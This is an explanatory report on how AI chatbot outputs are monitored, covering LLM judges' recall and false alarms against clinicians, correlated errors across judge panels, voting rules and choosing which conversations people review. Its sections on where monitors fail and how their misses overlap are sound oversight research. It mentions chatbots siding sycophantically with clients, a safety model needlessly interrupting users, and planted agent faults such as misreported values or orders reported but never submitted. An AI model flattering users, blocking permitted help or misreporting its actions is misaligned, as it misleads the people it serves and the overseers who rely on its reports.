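| Model giving the advice | Answers checked | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 33 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 9 | 8 |
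| o3 | 231 | 10 | 9 |

The filter removed two-thirds of the harmful answers from the weakest model but only one from each of the two strongest. The counts for the strong models are small, but a plausible explanation is that a better chatbot makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are hard for a judge to detect. If so, a company should measure its judge's recall again when it upgrades the chatbot, because recall may fall even though the judge has not changed.

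### Flagging far too much

Judges can also be much stricter than clinicians. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, studied medical answers that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information to support it. The judge, a small model called GPT-5.4-nano, rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe, whereas the majority of the physicians rated only 6.7% unsafe. It caught all eight answers that the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged about 45 others, so its precision was 15%.

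Afrasyab describes the judge as a sensitive screen that rarely misses an unsafe answer. The evidence is thin because it rests on very few unsafe answers. Even a further set of 72 answers, chosen to include more of them, contained only six that most of the physicians called unsafe. The judge flagged all six, but a judge that catches only 61% of unsafe answers overall could plausibly have done the same.

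The false alarms are better established, and they could mislead a company that used the judge's flags to measure its failure rate. Someone who read only the judge's report would conclude that nearly half of the answers were dangerous. A company might respond by making its chatbot more cautious, which can make it less useful to its users. When Afrasyab told the models to withhold a diagnosis if information was missing, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases that did contain enough information. A separate judge scored those diagnoses and clinicians have not checked its verdicts, so that drop is also provisional.

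### Where judges and clinicians agree

The best result for a judge on real conversations comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose chatbot answers patients' questions before and after surgery. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges from 112 patients. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and resolved any disagreements, with help from a third when necessary.

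| | Judge: incorrect | Judge: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: incorrect | 322 | 35 | 357 |
| Physicians: correct | 50 | 878 | 928 |

The judge's recall in detecting incorrect answers was therefore 90% and its precision 87%. The paper treats a correct answer as the thing to detect, so its "sensitivity" of 94.6% is what other studies would call specificity. With four categories, which also recorded whether the question was within the chatbot's remit, the judge and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of exchanges.

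Several features of the design probably helped. The judge received the medical material the chatbot had retrieved and could also consult a separate collection of approved guidance. Its prompt told it to decide first whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and then whether the answer was right. The team refined the prompt on 132 physician-written questions, then applied it unchanged to the real exchanges. Unlike Flo's Critic, this judge still performed well when the team switched from written cases to real patients.

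The task may also have been easier. Physicians marked 28% of the answers as incorrect, compared with about 1% at Flo. The Mayo team counted an answer as incorrect if the chatbot failed to find relevant material or needlessly sent someone to the emergency services, and a judge may recognise such failures more easily than a subtle medical error. The high failure rate also raises the judge's precision. If only 1% of the answers were incorrect, a judge with the same recall and specificity would be right in about one of every seven flags. The judge and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share errors, as Collaco and colleagues acknowledge.

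Other judges agree with clinicians on some qualities and not on others. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Williams and colleagues (not the OpenAI paper described earlier) that used real questions from community health workers. The best judge matched human evaluators on only four of 11 criteria, and results varied by model and language. A good overall result therefore gives little assurance about any single criterion, such as safety.

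Some apparent false alarms may be errors that the clinicians let through. Kaumenova and colleagues found that their experts had accepted several answers that breached the preparation instructions, and that DeepSeek-R1 had flagged them. One answer wrongly described Tylenol as an anti-inflammatory drug. Another told a patient that instant ramen was allowed without specifying low-fibre noodles. The experts considered both mistakes harmless, but the flags were correct. At the Mayo Clinic, physicians accepted 50 answers that the judge rejected. The judge labelled half of them incomplete or not specific enough, and flagged three for lacking an important safety warning. Studies that treat the clinicians' verdict as the truth count all of these rejections as false alarms, so they may understate the judge's precision somewhat.

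All of these medical studies ran their judges only on stored conversations, published cases or simulated dialogues, so the results do not show whether using a judge in live care would make patients safer.

### What a stronger model can fix

Using a more capable judge does little to make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ at least tenfold. Each judge decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, and was scored on the average of recall and specificity, for which chance is 50%. The three judges scored between 57% and 59% without the document and between 78% and 80% with it. A future model with wider knowledge might recognise more false claims unaided, but it would still need the document to check claims about a private policy or a patient's record.

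Newer models also miss problems when the evidence is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if documents were up to date. Given an incomplete record to check against, the judges missed problems that they had caught from the documents' text alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model caught most or all of the missed problems again, and a Claude model caught seven of eight. But the false alarms that the record had prevented also returned. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the text, without weighing the two case by case. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed smaller effects.

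Stronger models detect omissions better. When Fox and colleagues let their judge reason at length before answering, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. With the same prompt, a Gemini judge flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and fewer than 4% of the complete ones, which the GPT-family judge could not do. But extra reasoning improved detection of added and altered facts even more, so the gap between the two kinds of error grew. Dividing the task into specific checks worked better than extra reasoning alone, with a score of 0.79 on the same notes.

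Claude Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model, when Afrasyab had it score the same answers. The two disagreed on 1,162 of 3,534 answers, and in all but 15 of those only GPT-5.4-nano called the answer unsafe. Clinicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and Sonnet had passed, and they agreed with Sonnet every time. But in the set of 72 answers chosen to include more unsafe ones, Sonnet had scored only one that most of the clinicians called unsafe. That is too few to estimate Sonnet's recall or tell whether it missed more failures than GPT-5.4-nano.

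The choice of judge also affected how large an improvement appeared. Telling the models to withhold a diagnosis when information was missing reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano, but by 13.1 points according to Sonnet. GPT-5.4-nano was stricter than Sonnet by 54 points on answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by only about five points on answers from Grok 4.3. A company that used either judge to compare chatbots could mistake the judge's uneven strictness for a difference in safety.

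The evidence on leniency is too old to settle the matter. The highest approval rates in *CLExEval* came from models with about eight billion parameters, and companies can now use far more capable judges. The colonoscopy study included stronger judges, and GPT-5.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed more than 40% of the incorrect answers. But the study had only about 40 such answers, too few to reliably distinguish one judge from another. A more direct test would give current models the 142 outputs that physicians rejected, along with a similar number that physicians approved, so that a judge could not succeed by rejecting everything.

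## What a second or third automated evaluator adds

A company whose judge misses failures can look for a better judge or add another evaluator. After Flo's trial, McGee and colleagues recommended using more evaluators, provided they were more independent of one another. A second evaluator raises recall only by catching failures that the first one missed, so a company gains little by paying for one that misses the same failures.

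### How often two evaluators miss the same failure

Suppose two evaluators each miss a share q of all failures. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is q². With q = 10%, that is 1%, so a team that reads everything either evaluator flags would have a recall of 99%, instead of 90% with one evaluator.

In practice, some failures are hard for any evaluator to detect, so misses tend to coincide. The correlation r measures how closely. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both evaluators miss exactly the same failures. To bring r into the calculation, score each evaluator 1 for a failure it misses and 0 for a failure it catches. Each set of scores has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The covariance of the two sets is the share of failures that both miss, minus q². The correlation is the covariance divided by q(1 − q), so

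share missed by both = q² + r·q(1 − q).

The table applies this to two evaluators that each miss 10% of failures.

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | Recall if either flag counts | Share of the first evaluator's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 96.75% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 92.25% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

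A moderate correlation between the evaluators' misses removes much of the benefit of adding a second one. At r = 0.5, more than five times as many failures get past both evaluators as would if their misses were unrelated. But the second evaluator still catches nearly half of what the first one missed. If the two evaluators never miss the same failure, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.11 in this example).

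Medical researchers use the same formula to combine diagnostic tests. For instance, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies it to a blood test and a faecal test for an infection in sheep.

### Flagging if any, most or all evaluators flag

A company with several evaluators needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rules in medicine, which count a case as positive if any test is positive, if most are, or only if all are.

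The next table applies these rules to the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 200 failures. Each of the three evaluators has 90% recall and 99% specificity. In the correlated version, all three give the same verdict half of the time, as if they were one evaluator, and judge independently otherwise. This gives each pair a correlation of 0.5 for both misses and false flags.

| Rule | Failures caught, unrelated errors | False flags, unrelated errors | Failures caught, correlated errors | False flags, correlated errors |
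|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 180 | 998 | 180 | 998 |
| Any of three | 200 | 2,964 | 190 | 1,981 |
| At least two of three | 194 | 30 | 187 | 514 |
| All three | 146 | 0 | 163 | 499 |

Compared with using one evaluator, flagging a conversation when any of the three flags it can raise recall and the number of false flags but never lower either. Requiring all three to flag it can lower both but never raise either. If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, a majority vote catches more failures than one evaluator and removes 97% of the false flags. If their errors are correlated, it catches only seven more failures than one evaluator and leaves about half of the false flags.

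Correlation does have one advantage when evaluators tend to raise false alarms on the same conversations, because the "any" rule then sends fewer acceptable conversations to reviewers. Fanshawe and colleagues note the same effect in medical testing. A company that cares most about missed failures will usually prefer the "any" rule, even though its reviewers will read more false alarms.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the "any" rule on 492 database queries written by language models. Their panels of one to six judges approved a query only if every member called it correct, so one objection was enough to flag it. Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five approved far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones. Results for panels of the same size varied considerably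 depending on which models they contained.

The rule for combining verdicts also changes the failure rate that a company reports. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) describes tests of 12 models with harmful requests based on Korean culture, scored by two judges. On one set of requests, one judge rated 21.4% of the attempts as successful attacks and the other rated 23.3%. The rate was 30.9% if either judge's verdict was enough and 13.8% if both had to agree. The same models were the most and least vulnerable under every rule, so the choice of rule matters more for estimating a failure rate than for comparing models.

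### A rule-based checker and six judges on the same faults

The clearest evidence for combining different kinds of evaluator comes from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). The study concerned AI agents that look up results and submit orders for drugs, tests and referrals in patients' electronic records. It used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 300 tasks written by physicians, and 15 additional medication tasks.

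Two language models attempted every task twice, producing 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed two checks. One was the benchmark's grader, which compares answers with reference answers and applies rules to the orders. The other was a stricter rule-based checker that examined the agent's steps, for example, checking whether it looked up a required laboratory result before ordering a drug. Ghafouri added scripted runs where no suitable agent run existed, which brought the number of correct runs to 193.

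Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs, each with one planted fault. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as a trailing zero added to a number, to test whether the judges were reacting to any change at all. Six judges with between 8 and 120 billion parameters assessed every run separately. The table shows how many faults each method caught when the judges had the full record of the run and instructions to examine each step.

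| Planted fault | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
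| Order reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because the final answer and the order matched those in the correct run. It caught every other fault, but it relies on reference answers, which a company does not have for a real patient. The checker and the judges, which need no reference answers, together caught 97% of the faults (95% confidence interval, 95% to 98%).

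The checker missed 28.8% of the faults and the majority of judges missed 13.5%. If these misses had been unrelated, the two together would have missed 3.9% (the product of the two rates) and caught about 96%. The breakdown by fault type suggests that the methods were not independent, even though the observed result is close to that figure. For seven of the eight types, either the checker or the judges caught every fault. All the joint misses, about 12, must therefore have been misreported values, and the pair caught only about 80% of those.

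The close match depends on the 120 unit and code faults, most of which the checker missed and all of which the judges caught. Among the remaining faults, the checker caught 94% and the judges 81%. If their misses were independent, together they would have caught 99% of these faults. They caught about 96%, so they missed more than three times as many as expected. The gain in this study came mostly from combining two methods that covered different kinds of fault. A company can't assume the same gain from two evaluators that look for the same things.

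Combining judges with other judges helped much less. Individually, the six judges caught between 71% and 96% of the faults, averaging 84%. If their misses had been unrelated, a majority of at least four judges would have flagged about 94% of the faults, but the majority flagged 87%. The best single judge flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals, and the six combined did so about 85 points more often. Ghafouri attributes this small gain to the judges' largely overlapping errors.

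The misreported values suggest one reason for the overlap. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record but did not treat this as a reason to flag the run. Adding another judge with the same tolerance would not help catch such runs.

The 97% probably overstates what a hospital would achieve. The study used planted faults, and evaluators often do worse on errors that models make on their own. The study also could not measure the checker's false alarms, because every correct run had already passed the checker. The judges raised false alarms on 1% to 14% of the correct runs. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's flags would identify a real fault.

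A little evidence comes from errors that were not planted. The checker flagged nine of the 587 original runs that the grader accepted. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

In an early test of judge panels, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards its own members' outputs. Researchers later examined how much the members of such panels actually differ.

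*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a set covering 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a larger set with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may occur because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would affect people too.

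Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

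similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

They also took into account how much probability each model gave to each answer. By this measure, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If the trend has continued, replacing two weak judges with two strong ones would reduce the number of misses, but a larger share of them would coincide.

A judge's marks also depend on how similar it is to the chatbot. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

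Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what these shared errors do to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their majority as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

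effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation],

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At the same correlation, no number of judges could exceed 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. On a task like this, a company would therefore be wrong to treat unanimous approval as near-certainty. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a company would need correct labels to know which judge was best.

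Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could make any group of judges err together. But when Kohli applied the same formula to simulated panels drawn from the human labels, those panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The judges also had only about two effective votes on a separate test where they chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was not in doubt.

A larger panel hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three collections of the same kind. Other measures, which also account for how closely the judges' answers match the spread of human opinion, gave values from 2.3 to 6.5.

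A second judge is more useful than these figures may suggest. The effective number of votes applies when a company averages verdicts or takes a majority, and doesn't measure how many failures the "any" rule catches. If two judges each missed 10% of failures and their misses had Kohli's correlation of 0.391, 4.5% of failures would get past both. The second judge would catch 55% of the first one's misses, but there would be more false alarms. The correlation among misses of unsafe replies could be higher or lower, since Kohli's figure comes from a different task and covers all kinds of errors.

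A majority vote can make a shared error more frequent. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that check claims against evidence and can answer "conflicting" when sources disagree. On one collection, a single judge wrongly picked a side in 84.0% of the conflicting cases, while a majority of three did so in 88.7%. In most of these cases all three judges had picked a side, so voting could not correct the error. On a second collection, voting made no clear difference.

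Judges from different companies may also share a standard that clinicians reject. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of patients' messages and had judges from four companies decide whether the replies showed appropriate uncertainty. The judges each approved between 66% and 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The size of the gap depends on which clinician the judges are compared with, but a panel of these four judges would not have reproduced the stricter clinician's standard, however well its members agreed.

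### Running the same judge again

Running one judge several times is simpler than adding another model, and it reduces random error, since judges often change their verdicts on identical text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts from one judge agreed 86% of the time, compared with 76% for verdicts from different judges.

Running a judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helps catch a failure only if the judge flags that failure in more than half of its runs. Suppose the judge flags one failure in 70% of runs and another in 30%. A majority of five runs will flag the first 84% of the time and the second only 16% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is right. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a general proof of this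 for repeated samples from a model.

A company could instead flag the reply if any of the five runs flags it. This would raise the chance of catching the second failure from 30% to 83%, but it would also turn occasional false alarms into frequent ones. Neither a different rule nor more runs would catch a failure that the judge passes every time, such as an incomplete answer that it accepts because its rubric does not mention completeness.

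*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same split in an experiment on ranking answers. As judges repeated their judgements more times, the random part of their error fell steadily, but a systematic part remained. Consistency is also not a sign of accuracy, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring an answer because of its position.

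Small changes to the set-up don't add independent votes, either. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' output more random, the nine judges still had about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.9.

### Choosing evaluators that fail differently

Evaluators can differ in method, model family, information and rules. The evidence is strongest for varying the method, because Ghafouri's checker and judges each caught whole categories of fault that the other handled poorly. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes a similar argument about diagnostic tests, which it says are plausibly independent only when they rely on different biology, as when one looks for visible tissue damage and the other is a genetic test for the infection.

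But evaluators with different designs can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They expected these models to make errors on different cases from ordinary judges, which reason in words. They took one decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-scored text, 84 in total, and compared them with the verdicts of three ordinary judges. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were unrelated. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

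Some of these errors are debatable. The first decision model made 72 confident errors on texts that several people had scored, and in 62 of those cases the people had disagreed. Still, when Rao and Callison-Burch combined several evaluators' verdicts, the panel never did reliably better than its most accurate member.

Evaluators that often disagree do not necessarily complement each other. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a safety classifier agreed only weakly with two large judges (0.24 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the judges agreed closely with each other (0.80). These agreement figures alone don't show whether the classifier caught failures that both judges missed or was simply wrong more often.

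Using judges from different companies makes only a small difference. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. A better reason to use another company's model is to avoid having a chatbot judged by a model from its own maker. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, Afrasyab found that judges tended to favour replies from their own company's model, by enough to change which model appeared safest.

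The information a judge receives can matter more than the choice of model. When Ghafouri gave the judges only the agent's final answer, they could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Adding judges that saw only the final answer would not have helped, because the faulty and correct runs would have looked identical to them too. Kumar and colleagues found that a stronger model does little to make up for missing evidence. A company adding a second judge could therefore give it evidence that the first one lacks.

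Evaluators that use the same rules miss the same problems, so a second critic using Flo's 44 rules might have added little. Shared criteria may also have caused errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, where one decision model and all three ordinary judges scored texts lower than people did on six of the seven sets. The researchers suggest that the people followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but did not test this. If they are right, rewriting the criteria would help more than adding another judge.

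Evaluators can also lose their independence if they receive one another's verdicts, a problem that judging separately avoids. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes a panel of six models that flagged a message if more than half of them called it unsafe. The panel wrongly flagged 43% of harmless messages when the models received no verdicts from peers, and all of them when every model also received a wrong verdict from a peer.

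Replacing some of the most accurate judges on a panel with less accurate ones can make the panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were more varied. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Finding the right swaps required human labels.

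A company choosing a second evaluator should test it on failures that its current evaluator missed, because a high overall recall may come from catching the same easy cases. Such failures are scarce. Flo's clinicians found 47 inaccurate dialogues, and an evaluator with a recall of 90% would have missed about five of them. If a second evaluator caught three of those five, its true recall on such failures could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

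## Choosing which conversations people read

Flo could compare its Critic with clinicians only because the clinicians had read every response in the trial. A company with much more traffic has to choose which conversations its reviewers read, and that choice determines which failures they can find.

### Reading everything

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston hospital described their symptoms to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen. The physicians could interrupt if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop, but they never had to. After each chat, the physician corrected any errors with the patient on the same call.

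Full reading can reveal any failure that the reader recognises, including kinds that nobody has built an evaluator to detect, but not failures that become apparent only later. Brodeur and colleagues checked the patients' records eight weeks after their appointments and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had omitted the final diagnosis in about a tenth of cases. A physician watching the chat could not have known what later visits and tests would show.

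This arrangement needs a physician for every conversation, which is practical for 100 patients but not for a popular product. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, has a chatbot that coaches clients between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff and outside collaborators, describes how they monitored 352,649 conversations over about ten months. They decided against having people read every conversation because that would not scale and because reviewers' attention lapses when failures are rare.

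### How Grow Therapy divides its clinicians' time

Two language models process each message that a client sends to Grow's coach. One writes the reply, and the other, a safety model, checks for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. For milder concerns, the system asks whether the client is safe and offers resources. For serious ones, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their own clients' conversations, so people read some conversations outside the company's formal review.

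A separate judge scores every conversation on qualities including empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset. They prioritize conversations that the safety model flagged, and they oversample low-scoring and unusually long ones. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline.

The clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. This interrupted conversations that the coach could have continued, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Reading the conversations that triggered safety alarms is a good way to find needless referrals, because each one triggers an alarm. It cannot reveal a client in danger whose conversation triggered no alarm.

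They also found that the coach tended to side with clients in their conflicts with other people. It accepted a client's description of a friend or relative when it should have helped the client consider their own part in the dispute. The team traced part of the problem to the coach's memory. As the coach accumulated more of the client's account during a conversation, it increasingly adopted the client's emotional stance. Engineers reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model received. The effect of conversation length may be a reason to oversample long conversations, although Scult and colleagues do not say which part of the sample revealed the problem.

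They report that later evaluations found fewer needless referrals and less siding with clients. They give no figures for either, so readers cannot tell how much the changes helped or whether the safety model began to miss more people in danger.

Clinicians confirmed low quality in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say that the flags captured "a substantial proportion" of the quality problems, but they don't report recall. Recall depends on how many conversations the judge flags. If the judge flags a share f of all conversations, and the flagged ones are four times as likely to be poor, then

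recall = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f).

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that the conversations clinicians read were representative of the flagged and unflagged groups. If they were, and the judge flagged a tenth of the traffic, it would have missed more than two-thirds of the poor conversations. The article doesn't report what share of the traffic the judge flagged or how many conversations the clinicians read.

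A judge with a fourfold difference could still be good, depending on how many of the unflagged conversations clinicians considered poor. If they considered 20% of them poor, 80% of the judge's flags would be right, which would be very good, but if they considered only 1% poor, just 4% of the flags would be right. The ratio shows that the judge is better than chance at directing clinicians to poor conversations, but it shows little about how many they would miss if they relied on it.

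Clinicians were less likely to find a problem in a conversation the judge had flagged if the safety model had also intervened, often because the intervention had already steered the conversation towards what the client needed. A company that puts all of these conversations at the top of the review queue may therefore spend a lot of time on problems its live system has already handled. The company still needs to read some of these conversations to check that the interventions were appropriate, as Grow's clinicians do.

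Three of the five authors work for Grow, one advises it, and one collaborates with it on research. The two faults they describe are fairly convincing evidence that clinicians found problems worth fixing, since a company has little reason to invent defects in its own product. They would need to report the missing figures to support their broader conclusion that this system keeps clients safe.

### Reading the cases with the worst scores

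When reviewers can read only a fixed number of outputs, starting with the ones that look most likely to be wrong is a poor way to catch mistakes that look sound. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested several ways of ranking language models' answers to financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, rankings based on the models' outputs caught only 7% to 25% of the wrong answers that the models had given confidently. Choosing at random would have caught about 20%, so some of the rankings were worse than chance for these errors.

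Rankings based on the models' internal activity caught 26% to 40% of the confident errors, so even the better rankings left most of them unread. A company that rents a model from another developer usually has no access to its internal activity.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) recommends that a company first decide how much people can review, then test the ranking on labelled outputs from the system it plans to monitor. The company should also keep measuring errors among the answers it releases without review. Otherwise, wrong answers with high scores reach users unnoticed.

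A company might also give priority to errors that reviewers can correct easily. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 answers about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them wrong. Reviewers could check only 144 answers. One ranking used only the estimated chance of an error, while the other also used how serious the error was and how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. Nearly all the answers selected by each ranking were wrong, but a fixed rule could correct about 43 of the errors selected by the first ranking and about 102 of those selected by the second.

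The second ranking did this by missing other kinds of error. In one run, it selected 56 of the 60 answers with a wrong number, but none of the 60 that overstated the scope of their evidence. It also left more of the serious errors unread than the first ranking. The errors were planted and no people took part, so the figures don't predict how real reviewers would perform. But the experiment shows that a ranking can leave an entire category of error unread, however many times reviewers work through the top of the queue.

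### Disagreements, complaints and random draws

A company with two evaluators can have people read the conversations on which the evaluators disagree. The earlier example had 100,000 conversations with 200 failures. If each evaluator has 90% recall and 99% specificity, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they sort the conversations as follows.

| Verdicts | Conversations | Failures among them | Share containing a failure |
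|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 675 | 171 | 25% |
| Only one flags | 1,006 | 18 | 2% |
| Neither flags | 98,319 | 11 | 0.01% |

Someone looking for as many failures as possible should read the 675 conversations that both evaluators flagged before the 1,006 on which they disagreed. Those disagreements are more useful for learning which evaluator is wrong, and why. When Afrasyab's clinicians read similar disagreements, they sided with the more lenient judge.

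If people read only the conversations on which evaluators disagree, they will miss the errors that all the evaluators make. When the only labels are "flag" and "no flag", evaluators that are all wrong about a conversation have given it the same label. Kohli's judges often made the same errors.

User complaints do not depend on the evaluators, and they alerted Anthropic to the drop in Claude Code's quality. But users can complain only about failures they notice and mind. A client whose coach agrees that a friend is entirely to blame may leave the conversation satisfied. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong explanation of a symptom may never learn that it was wrong.

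A company can widen this source by collecting objections from people with relevant expertise. Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, labels each renewal as AI-generated for the pharmacist. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the pharmacist send any of these renewals to a physician. A pharmacist might notice a dangerous drug combination that the patient would miss, but can't easily tell whether the system failed to ask the patient about a new symptom.

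A random draw gives every conversation a known chance of being read, including those that look fine to every evaluator and every user. It is inefficient for finding rare failures and is mainly useful for checking the other methods. The sample's size determines how much it can prove about the remaining failures, but even a small sample should reveal problems that affect a large share of conversations, such as an AI coach habitually agreeing with its clients.

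If a company oversamples some conversations, it must correct for this before estimating an overall failure rate. For instance, Grow's clinicians deliberately read more low-scoring conversations, so the share of poor conversations among those they read would be higher than the share across the service.

### Reading less as experience grows

Some health companies read every conversation at first, then read fewer once they have experience of real use. Included Health, a US healthcare company, introduced an assistant built on GPT-4 to half of its patient population in the summer of 2025. Physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read all of its clinical interactions every day for seven weeks. The company's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* reports that 96% of the reviewed responses were clinically accurate.

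The daily reading also tested the classifier that sorted patients' questions into standard, high-risk and emergency. The classifier handled 80% of the questions appropriately. It failed to trigger the safeguard in 1.7% of high-risk cases, although the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to suitable care. The company could count these misses because its staff had read the conversations that the classifier had marked as safe. The company's summary does not give the number of high-risk cases, so the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower. It also does not explain why the company chose seven weeks.

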